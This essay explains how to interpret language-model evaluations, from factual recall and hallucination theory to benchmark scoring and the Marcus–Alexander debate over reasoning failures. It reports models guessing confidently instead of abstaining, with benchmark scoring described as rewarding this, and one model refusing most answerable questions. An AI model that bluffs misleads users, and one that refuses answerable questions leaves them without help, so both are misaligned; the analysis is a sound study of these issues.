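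The size of the discount should depend on how much of a model's lead remains when style is held equal. In an invented example, a new model beats an old one in 60% of votes, but only 52% after controlling for style. Its lead in the Bradley–Terry score falls from 0.41 to 0.08, so about four fifths of the advantage was associated with length and formatting. The true difference in quality may lie between the two figures, since some of the extra length may have been useful explanation.

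There is less reason to discount a gain in votes when the judges can run the code, know the subject or have time to look things up. The gain needs hardly any discount if it also appears on questions with known answers that the developers did not train the model on. If a model wins more votes but answers no more of these questions correctly, it may well be more pleasant to use, but the votes are little evidence that it is more capable.

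## Where factual mistakes come from

Preference training can make a false answer more convincing, but a false answer often starts with a fact the model never learned. For three years, Bojie Li, chief scientist of Pine AI, and a few colleagues asked new models about Hackergame, a yearly hacking contest at a Chinese university (Li, 2026, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*). In May 2024, GPT-4o correctly identified Hackergame as a contest but invented the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenges from the 2023 contest.

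GPT-4o did not have the names, and it made some up instead of saying so. A model can improve on one of these failures without improving on the other.

### What a model has to store

A model that has learned how to add can work out that 347 + 586 is 933, but not that Stephen King's novel *The Shining* came out in 1977, because no rule makes that year more likely than 1976. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses the novel to explain the difference between systematic facts, which follow from rules, and arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only from text that states them.

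Arbitrary facts take up space in a model's parameters. In experiments that Li cites, language models could store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If a university's founding year could be any of about 500 years, specifying it takes about 9 bits, because 2⁹ is 512. The year therefore uses the capacity of roughly two to five parameters, and better training can't reduce the 9 bits. Li also cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise everything in Wikidata, a public database of facts.

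To test how much a model's knowledge depends on its size, Li assembled 1,400 questions. Of these, 557 came from Wikidata, and many of those asked when a bridge, museum or journal was built or founded. Another 345 asked for a computer scientist's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. GPT-5 wrote most of the rest. Li sorted the questions into seven levels of difficulty using six models of increasing size. A question went into the third level, for example, if a model with 7.6 billion parameters got it wrong and one with 32 billion got it right.

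Li removed 89 questions that were ambiguous or had a wrong recorded answer, then compared 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Size alone accounted for 91% of the variation in the scores.

Li then checked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Newer models do much better on many reasoning tests, a trend known as the "densing law", which holds that ability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. Models twice the size scored about 4.5 points higher on Li's questions. If the densing law applied to these questions, models of a fixed size should have gained that much every three and a half months, or about 1.3 points a month. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found a gain of 0.13 points a month, which is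 statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Li made the same calculation for four well-known tests, using scores that developers had published for between 10 and 30 models:

| Test | What it mainly requires | Gain per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | reasoning about difficult science questions | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 0.82 points |
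| MMLU | the same, with easier questions | 0.58 points |
| SimpleQA | short factual answers | 0.03 points |

The study is a single-author preprint, and an AI coding agent did the planning, coding, experiments and writing under Li's direction. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reproduced the first version and found two serious problems. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and the code raised negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. Li had also used the test to estimate model sizes that developers keep secret. Correcting the two problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that the first version had taken about four days and that nobody had reviewed it. Even the revised method estimates a model's size only to within a factor of about three in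 either direction.

The result about time is much more robust, because it held in every variation that Sturb and LawrenceC tried. They point out that the densing law was not meant to cover the recall of facts, so the result shows a limit of the law rather than refuting it.

A model's size limits how many facts it can hold, and the training text largely determines which ones it learns. People writing about a famous bridge use its name, but few mention when it opened. For the most prominent places and institutions in Li's sample, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%. For the most obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%.

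### Facts that appear only once

No model can store a fact that its training text leaves out. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) showed that counting the facts that appear exactly once in the text gives an estimate of how many false statements such gaps will cause.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training text states people's birthdays 100 million times, and that 20 million of these statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. If a reader has seen every statement except one chosen at random, there is a 20% chance that the missing statement is the only mention of that birthday and so is new to the reader. For someone who has read the whole text, the next birthday statement should therefore also be new about 20% of the time. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, and it goes back to Alan Turing.

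If people ask the model about birthdays in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about 20% of their questions will be about birthdays it has never seen. Any date it gives for one of these has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The model would make these mistakes even if it had memorised all 20 million single mentions, because the missing birthdays aren't in the text.

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, including Kalai and Vempala, extended the result to cover questions and the answer "I don't know". For arbitrary facts, they proved that with 99% probability:

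error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ W − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − calibration error

The singleton rate is the share of statements that are the only mention of a fact, here 20%. N is the number of statements, and W is the number of possible wrong answers. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is about 0.5%. With 100 million statements, the third term is about 1.5%. A model with no calibration error would therefore give a wrong date for at least 18% of the questions. The researchers also proved that some method has an error rate of at most about 20% in this example, so the lower limit is close to the best achievable result.

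A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often things happen, as when it rains on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because the prediction loss rises when their probabilities do not match the text. Biographies normally give a date of birth and rarely say that the writer does not know it, so a model that predicts biographies well will also give dates, whether or not it has learned them.

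The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable for a finished assistant. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and returns "I don't know" for everything else never hallucinates, though it would be useless at predicting text. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory in a controlled setting and reduced hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating the model to put more probability on the facts it had learned well.

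More training text would leave fewer gaps, but it would not eliminate false statements. *Innovation* (2026) shows that one form of Kalai and Vempala's limit falls to zero once the training text is large enough, but it also proves that a model that goes beyond the statements it has seen must still produce false ones at a comparable rate.

Some mistakes don't come from missing facts. When the OpenAI researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. One likely reason is that the model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out first and counts correctly. Models also repeat errors from their training text, and one could easily learn the false claim that the Moon does not rotate.

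### Why guessing pays

Kalai's own birthday is an arbitrary fact that few texts mention. The OpenAI researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for it and told the model to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because the correct date is in autumn.

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" in such cases. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of this work, that the usual way of scoring models discourages this answer. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model can gain a point by guessing at no risk to its score.

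Take two models that each know the answers to 600 out of 1,000 questions. One abstains on the other 400, and the other guesses and gets 40 of them right. The numbers are invented:

| | Abstains when unsure | Always guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 640 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 360 |
| Score with no penalty for wrong answers | 600 | 640 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 point | 600 | 280 |
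| Score with a penalty of 9 points | 600 | −2,600 |

With no penalty, the model that makes 360 false statements comes out ahead. To discourage guesses that have less than a chosen probability t of being right, a test can subtract t ÷ (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model's answer is right with probability p, its expected score is then:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% to a penalty of 9.

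The researchers at OpenAI proposed adding such penalties to the tests that developers already care about, and stating the threshold in the instructions. Of the ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contained an invented detail. The researchers doubt that separate tests for hallucination can solve the problem while guessing still raises a model's scores on all the others.

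Their argument proves that guessing is the best strategy under this kind of scoring. It does not measure how many of today's mistakes the scoring has caused, and developers have other reasons to want confident answers, such as raters preferring them. There is better evidence that post-training in general affects how much models guess. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, but they matched less closely afterwards.

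Li's results also show that models differ greatly in how they handle questions they cannot answer. When GPT-4.1 did not give a right answer on the three hardest levels, it gave a wrong one at least 98% of the time instead of admitting that it did not know. The figure was 3% to 4% for the smallest versions of GPT-5, 89% to 97% for Google's smaller Gemma models, and 11% on average for Anthropic's Claude models. Such large differences between one company's models are hard to explain by what the models know, and Li attributes them to changes in training.

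Abstaining has a drawback too, because a model may withhold answers it could have got right. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51% on Li's questions, compared with 73% for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the fifth level, the newer model declined to answer 85% of the questions and the older one 15%. If the newer model was at least as capable of answering correctly, most of the drop came from its refusals. The scores cannot confirm this, because Li gave no points for either a wrong answer or a refusal.

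### Familiar names and missing details

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some internal signal of whether it can answer correctly. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports evidence that such signals exist. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, to find patterns that indicate whether the model recognises a particular athlete or film. By altering these patterns, they could make the model refuse questions about people it recognised, or invent details about people it did not recognise and would otherwise have declined to discuss. The patterns came from a base model but also affected when the chat version refused, which suggests that post-training made use of an existing signal.

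In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described how a similar signal can fail in their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model seemed to decline questions about people by default, but a familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, set off activity that suppressed this default. The researchers suggested that a model may invent an answer when a name is familiar enough to suppress the default but the model has not learned the detail in question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title of a famous paper by other people.

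This would explain GPT-4o's answer about Hackergame, since the model had learned that the contest existed but not what its challenges were called. It also fits Li's finding that models got 37% to 47% of questions about founding years wrong, but fewer than 1% of questions about capitals. A text that mentions a country's capital usually names it, whereas a famous museum's founding year may appear only in an article on its history. But models might make more mistakes about founding years just because the years appear rarely in text, without any faulty signal. The studies of internal activity also cover only a few models, and newer ones have replaced them all.

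### Counting wrong answers and abstentions

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), measures separately how much a model knows and how often it guesses. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The models have no web search or other tools, and they are told to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

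A second AI model sorts each response into one of four groups. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, for example, "24.8" is correct and "25" is partially correct because it is not precise enough. "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model is not certain counts as not attempted. Artificial Analysis then calculates three figures:

accuracy = correct ÷ all questions

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

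hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The index subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so a guess raises a model's expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 67%. Its index, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 43, just below the 44 of the leader, GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 therefore answered about 24% of the questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, was about 24 ÷ 33, or 73%. (Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 77%.) It abstained or was only partially correct on the remaining 9% of questions.

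The same arithmetic works for older models, whose results appear in the paper by Jackson and colleagues, in Artificial Analysis's announcement and, for Gemini 3 Pro, in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding:

| Model | When tested | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
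| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 53% | 41% | 88% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |

Fable 5.1 gave fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus but had a much higher hallucination rate. Claude 4.1 Opus did not correctly answer 64% of the questions, and it answered about half of those wrongly instead of declining to answer. Fable 5.1 did not correctly answer only 33%, but it answered nearly three quarters of those wrongly. The questions Fable 5.1 missed are probably also harder, which makes the two rates difficult to compare.

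MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 1%. Of the questions it did not get right, it answered about 1% wrongly and either abstained or gave a partially correct answer on the rest. This rate does not measure how many questions a model can answer. If MiniCPM5-1B hypothetically got 5% of all questions right, it would be wrong on about 1% and would abstain or be partially correct on the other 94%.

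A program that abstained on every question would do even better, with a hallucination rate of 0%. Its index would also be 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested, because only three scored above zero. They did not consider this a practical problem, since every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. However, MiniCPM5-1B comes much closer to abstaining on every question than those models did. Readers therefore need to know a model's accuracy to judge its hallucination rate.

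### Mistakes in everyday use

Artificial Analysis arrived at Fable 5.1's 24% by choosing questions that are difficult for leading models, withholding web search and counting only short answers. The figure doesn't show how often the model misleads people in ordinary use, where questions are often easier but answers are longer and have room for more mistakes.

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a study of how chat assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading references, appeared in 31% of the answers, and major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information,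 appeared in 20%.

The 20% figure is the one to use for factual mistakes, because the 45% also includes answers with correct facts but faulty sourcing. It comes from mid-2025 assistants, whose models have since been replaced, and from questions about news, where the right answer can change overnight. It also measures the share of answers with mistakes, which can be much higher than the share of claims that are false. For example, if every answer makes ten claims and each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, about 18% of answers will contain at least one false claim.

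Longer answers are also harder to check automatically. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests models by asking for a short overview of a person, place or thing, including three particular facts. One question asks for about 200 words on the actor Robin Williams, with his occupation, place of birth and children. A program first compares the answer with an encyclopedia's description to see whether the model has described the right person, then checks the three facts one by one. The test can therefore distinguish a model that has never learned about somebody from one that has learned the outline but invents the details. The first check agreed with human judgement 79% of the time and the second 88%, so some of the errors the test reports are mistakes made by the checking program.

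### What web search changes

A model with web search does not have to store a fact in its parameters, because it can copy the answer from a web page. This helps most with rare facts, which models, especially small ones, often have not learned. The OpenAI researchers cite several studies in which search reduced hallucination. Li cites work from 2023 in which looking facts up succeeded on obscure subjects where the model's memory failed.

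The assistants in the broadcasters' study could search the web, but a fifth of their answers still contained major inaccuracies. A search can return outdated or wrong information, and the model can misreport what an accurate page says. For instance, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death, which any recent news page on the papacy would have reported.

A model also needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis' announcement of its *AA-Omniscience* test (2025) gives the example of a question about "MCP" in software, which stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other programs. A model that has not learned this may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and base its answer on irrelevant pages. Search does not help with counting letters either, and when it finds nothing, a model that has learned to guess may still do so. OpenAI adds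 that some questions have no answer that anybody could find, so even a model with search must decline to answer them to avoid false statements.

The model must also detect when it needs to search. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may work well with search tools because they are better at identifying which questions to look up. Haiku got only 16% of the questions right from memory, but the system can run a search when the model detects that it lacks an answer. If a model confidently invents the names of a contest's challenges, the system has no reason to look them up.

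## What a mistake shows about capability

When a model invents the names of a contest's challenges, it lacks a fact and outputs a guess without marking it as one. Other mistakes look more serious because the prompt contains what the model needs to answer correctly. Gary Marcus has collected such mistakes since GPT-2. In June 2022 he began a public argument about them with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten.

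### Old failures and a newer model

In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, Marcus called GPT-2's sentences remarkably fluent. He was impressed that it continued "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", but when he replaced Athens with the Greek island of Mykonos, it wrote "Creole". Its answers also changed from one try to the next. After a prompt about a man from Delphi, which explained that Delphi is in Greece, it gave his most likely language as Greek, then Latin, then Coptic Arabic. Marcus concluded that even enormous amounts of text had produced only superficial and unreliable knowledge, and that it was time to consider other approaches.

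Later that year, he and Ernest Davis wrote longer prompts for GPT-3. Alexander then put failed prompts from both rounds to a newer version of GPT-3 for his blog post *My Bet* (2022). These are some of them, shortened:

| Prompt | Older answer | Newer GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| I put two trophies on a table and add another. The total is | five (GPT-2) | three |
| I put one cookie on each of four plates. The number of cookies is | 24 (GPT-2) | 4 |
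| I left my keys in a pub and went home. My keys are now | in a little tower in England (GPT-2) | in my purse |
| You have poured some grape juice into your cranberry juice. You are thirsty, so you | drink it and die (GPT-3) | take a sip to see if it tastes bad |
| The dining table is wider than the doorway, so you will have to | saw the door in half (GPT-3) | take the legs off the table |
| My clothes are still at the dry cleaner's. Where are they? | I have a lot of clothes (GPT-3) | at the dry cleaner's |

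Alexander counted between five and seven right answers to the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked them. On the six GPT-3 prompts, he gave the newer model 4.5 points. The half point was for a prompt about a lawyer whose suit is stained and who owns a stylish bathing suit. Both versions of GPT-3 had him wear the bathing suit to court, but the newer one added that this would not normally be appropriate.

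Alexander argued that Marcus's examples did not reveal whatever the models were supposed to lack, because every failure disappeared within a year or two, in the next model. He did not think this proved Marcus wrong, since someone could improve ELIZA to notice when a user said "Hello" in the middle of a long conversation, and it would still have nothing like human intelligence.

### Retesting only the failures

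Davis noticed that Alexander had retested only the prompts that the older models got wrong, so he could find improvement but not deterioration.

Imagine a model that gets each of 100 questions right half the time, at random. In the first run it fails 50 of them. If someone retests those 50 on the same model, it will get about 25 right, and half of its failures will seem to have gone away. A retest of all 100 questions would show what happened:

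| | Right in second run | Wrong in second run |
|---|---|---|
| Right in first run | 25 | 25 |
| Wrong in first run | 25 | 25 |

The model scores 50 both times because it gets 25 more questions right the second time but also gets 25 wrong that it had answered correctly before. Someone who retests only the questions it failed the first time will miss the 25 new errors.

In the 2020 experiments, GPT-3 sometimes failed a prompt at one setting and succeeded on it at another. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, published all 157 of their tests, including the successes. They ran most prompts at two settings, one that always chose the most probable next token and one that chose partly at random. Of the first 22 prompts run at both, GPT-3 failed 14 at the more random setting but succeeded on seven of those at the other. It failed eight at the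 less random setting and succeeded on only one of those at the other, so many of the mistakes were more than bad luck. But at least two of the six failures in the magazine article, those about the table and about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, had a reasonable answer at the other setting.

Marcus and Davis also selected their prompts for difficulty. They first tried each one on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and dropped those it handled well. They kept no record of how many they dropped, and called their totals of 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers "essentially meaningless".

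Two years later, Davis and Marcus nevertheless used those totals as a baseline. For *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), they ran 80 of the prompts through the newer version, and successes rose only from 45% to 50%. Some answers got worse. For example, when asked how many frogs are on a log if there were six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but five in 2022.

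With so few tests, a difference of five percentage points could easily be chance, but the real improvement could equally be ten points. The marking was also strict. For a diner who had soup but no spoon, the model suggested asking the waiter for one, but Davis and Marcus counted the answer as a failure because it added that the diner could ask for a fork or a straw. Counting successes and failures also misses some kinds of progress. Davis and Marcus acknowledged that the newer version rarely gave absurd answers or wandered off the subject, and that its errors had become subtler.

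Davis's objection weakens one of Alexander's two results more than the other. A model that gets each question right half the time would score at least four out of six in about a third of retests, so a score of 4.5 is poor evidence that the newer GPT-3 was better than the older one. GPT-2 started much lower, at about 21% on a small test of Marcus's own. A model at that level would get five or more of nine prompts right only about 2% of the time, so the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was almost certainly real, and Marcus agreed.

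### Better answers and a model of the world

In his reply, *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given example correctly. But he saw "zero qualitative change", because the systems still had no internal model of the physical and social world. In his view, they gave better answers because they had learned from more examples of how people put words together. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of new failures in GPT-4 within a day.

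Alexander declined, since he expected the same thing. He asked in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* why the improvement should stop short of human level if, say, GPT-2 could solve 20% of all the reasoning problems one might give a person and GPT-3 could solve 40%. Marcus expected later models to solve more, and had not named a type of problem that they would never solve. Alexander also questioned whether people have a separate ability to model the world. He gave the questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. He argued that nobody would say the child was missing a part of the mind that adults have, so perhaps ordinary pattern-matching becomes a model of the world when there is enough of it.

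Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift* that he had only ever called the failures evidence, not proof. He cited a 442-author study of many language tasks, in which larger models did better on some tasks but not on others. He put the probability that general AI would need a fundamentally new approach at 90%, while Alexander put it at 60%.

Particular failures went away, as Alexander expected, and people kept finding new ones, as Marcus expected. But both men had predicted both outcomes, so neither settles whether the models had a model of the world. Later models do not cleanly test what size can achieve either, because so much of their improvement has come from post-training and reasoning steps.

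### The bet about pictures

Alexander made a $100 bet with one of his readers, Vitor, about programs that draw pictures from descriptions. In 2022 the best of them, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, often mixed up which object had which property. When Alexander asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the astronaut might wear the lipstick. Vitor thought solving this would take a real model of the world. The bet covered five descriptions, including a llama with a bell on its tail and a raven on a woman's shoulder with a key in its mouth. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a program got every detail right in at least one of ten pictures for three of the five descriptions.

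He declared victory after three months. Readers protested, and staff at Surge, a company that evaluates AI output, ruled against him. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, his post of 2025, gives the scores along the way:

| Date | Program | Descriptions drawn correctly | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 | Surge (Alexander had claimed 3) |
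| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander; Gwern Branwen, the agreed referee, confirmed the win |

Image models managed to draw the llama with its bell later than many people expected. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 forecasters together gave a 90% chance that Surge would award Alexander the win in 2023.

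Alexander took the result as support for his view that "real understanding" consists of matching deeper patterns, though he thought people still had a large advantage in acting as agents. He also tried a harder prompt, which asked for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. GPT-4o did not get it quite right.

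Marcus conceded the bet the next day, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, but denied that the result showed a general skill. Developers can, deliberately or not, train a program on any prompt that has been public for three years. People had voiced the same suspicion about text. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes a question that had once produced various kinds of nonsense and now produced the same sensible answer every time. Alexander had guarded against such training in 2022 by also trying prompts similar to Marcus's, but the five descriptions in the bet were fixed in advance.

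Marcus wrote new prompts. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour, and predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

Willison (2026) shows an April 2026 picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a pelican on a bicycle, with an astronaut riding the pelican, a horse riding the astronaut and a police car in pursuit. The horse is a joke at the critics' expense, referring to Marcus's 2022 essay "Horse Rides Astronaut". But this is a single picture that somebody thought worth posting, so it doesn't show how often such attempts would fail.

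### Competence and performance

Alexander thought that poorly worded prompts caused some of GPT-3's wrong answers. GPT-2 had continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", which Marcus marked wrong because people in Trenton, New Jersey, mostly speak English. GPT-3 also wrote "Spanish". But Americans seldom tell each other that they speak fluent English. When Alexander changed the prompt to "If someone grew up in Trenton, their first language is most likely", GPT-3 wrote "English".

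Linguists distinguish between competence, what someone knows or can do, and performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A tired person who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). One of his examples is that image-recognition programs sometimes label meaningless static as a familiar object. The program has to choose from a fixed list of objects, whereas a person can say "static", which makes the mistake look like one no person would make. When experimenters made people choose labels for such images too, their choices matched the program's more often than chance would predict.

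Firestone proposes giving people and machines the same constraints before comparing them. For a language model, this might mean telling it what sort of text to produce. The original GPT-3 was a base model, so it could well continue a silly story in a silly way. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* describes an attempt to prevent this. The prompt introduced Stephen Hawking as a very smart man who answers questions clearly and correctly, then asked him the questions Marcus had used to test GPT-2, and GPT-3 got all of them right.

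Marcus and Davis had expected this kind of reply. They had themselves found a wording in which GPT-3 called the mixture of cranberry and grape juice safe, but they argued in the magazine article that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. This is a fair complaint for someone who has to rely on the model. It is weaker as an argument about what the model has learned, because a right answer under one natural wording must come from something the model learned.

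The appeal to competence can also excuse any mistake, because a defender can always say that the model has the ability but something got in the way. A credible excuse should name the obstacle, and removing that obstacle should produce right answers to new questions as well as the old one.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf use the term "anthropocentric bias" for judging language models unfairly by human standards, and they describe two forms of it. One is overlooking an obstacle that matters to models but hardly to people. If a researcher asks a model whether a sentence is grammatical, the result depends on both the model's command of grammar and its ability to answer questions about grammar. Comparing the probabilities it gives to two sentences, as BLiMP does, tests only its command of grammar. A limit on answer length is another such obstacle, because it can deprive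 a model of the intermediate steps it needs.

The other bias is to dismiss a method because people do not use it. The tiny network that learned to add by rotating around a circle used a method that schools do not teach, but it correctly answered sums it had not been trained on. Marcus's objection that GPT-3 merely matches patterns is open to the charge of bias only where those patterns work on new cases.

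### Weighing four kinds of mistake

Some mistakes are stronger evidence than others that a model lacks a capability. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the mistake if the model has the capability by its probability if the model lacks it. A ratio near 1 means the mistake is almost no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence against the capability.

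Take again a system that may or may not be able to prepare a small firm's accounts, with a 20% probability that it can. The probabilities below are invented, and each row starts again from 20%:

| Mistake | If it can do the job | If it cannot | Ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the wrong founding year for a little-known museum | 50% | 60% | 0.83 | 17% |
| Adds up a list of invoices in the prompt wrongly | 2% | 30% | 0.07 | 2% |
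| Gives two different totals for the same month in a short report | 5% | 40% | 0.13 | 3% |
| Misreads a simple date after solving a hard tax problem | 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 8% |

Not knowing a rare fact is weak evidence about a model's ability at other tasks. Even Claude Fable 5.1 got about a quarter of the AA-Omniscience questions wrong. Such a mistake matters more if the job requires knowing the fact. An accountant can look up a museum's age but should know what depreciation is.

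Wrong inferences from facts in the prompt are better evidence about capability, because a gap in the training text can't explain them. GPT-2's 24 cookies and GPT-3's five frogs are examples. Such errors are weaker evidence when the task has a known obstacle, as counting letters does, or when the question is ambiguous, like the one about Trenton.

Leading models now rarely contradict themselves within a few sentences, so when a model does, it is a warning sign about its capability. A contradiction in a text of 500 sentences is much weaker evidence, since even a strong model has many chances to make one.

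When a system solves a hard problem and then fails at an easy one, the two results have to be weighed together. Suppose the system would solve the hard tax problem 60% of the time if it could do the accounts, and 5% of the time if it could not. That gives the success a likelihood ratio of 12. Multiplying this by 0.33 for the misread date gives 4, which raises the probability that the system can do the accounts from 20% to 50%, although the mistake alone would have lowered it. If the system had memorised the answer to the tax problem, the success would count for much less and the mistake would outweigh it.

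How often a system makes a mistake can matter more than what kind of mistake it is. Using the figures in the table, one wrong sum in one attempt lowers the probability from 20% to 2%. But if a tester sets 20 such sums and the system gets exactly one wrong, the probability rises to 91%, because that result is about 40 times as likely from a capable system as from one that fails 30% of the time. A reader who saw only the published failure would draw the opposite conclusion, so it was valuable that Marcus and Davis also published the successes in their tests.

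### Explaining a concept and misusing it

Some contradictions only appear when a tester tests the same knowledge in different ways. Marina Mancoridis, Keyon Vafa and colleagues looked for them in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, but when asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered no.

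"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. A model that defined a concept correctly then had to use it by recognising, writing or editing examples. On recognising examples, the models had an average "potemkin rate" of 0.55, on a scale where 0 means no errors and 1 means doing no better than chance.

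The rate of 0.55 means that the models were wrong about 27% of the time, because the scale runs from 0 for perfect answers to 1 for guessing, and a guess is wrong half the time. That is a lot of mistakes for something they could define, but most of their answers were right.

The study's main argument is that a few good questions can test a student's understanding of a concept because people misunderstand it in a limited number of ways, which those questions can rule out. If a model can misunderstand the concept in ways that no person would, it may answer the same questions correctly without understanding it. A fluent definition is then much weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a student.

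The size of the difference is less clear. Students also recite definitions they cannot apply. Rhyme is a poor test of understanding for a system that receives text as tokens and never hears it. Most of the seven models also answered without working through intermediate steps, and newer models have since replaced them, so the rates are out of date. The method is still useful. A tester asks a model to define a concept, apply it and then judge that application, and checks whether the three answers agree.

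### Hard questions right and easy ones wrong

People expect someone who can solve a hard problem to solve easier ones too. Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested whether this holds for language models in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information, and asked people how hard they expected the questions to be.

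The models made more mistakes on questions that people found harder, but even the best models weren't completely reliable at any level of difficulty. Larger models and those with more post-training had improved mostly on hard questions and still made mistakes on easy ones. They also declined to answer less often than the older models, and gave plausible wrong answers to many of the questions they no longer avoided. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones.

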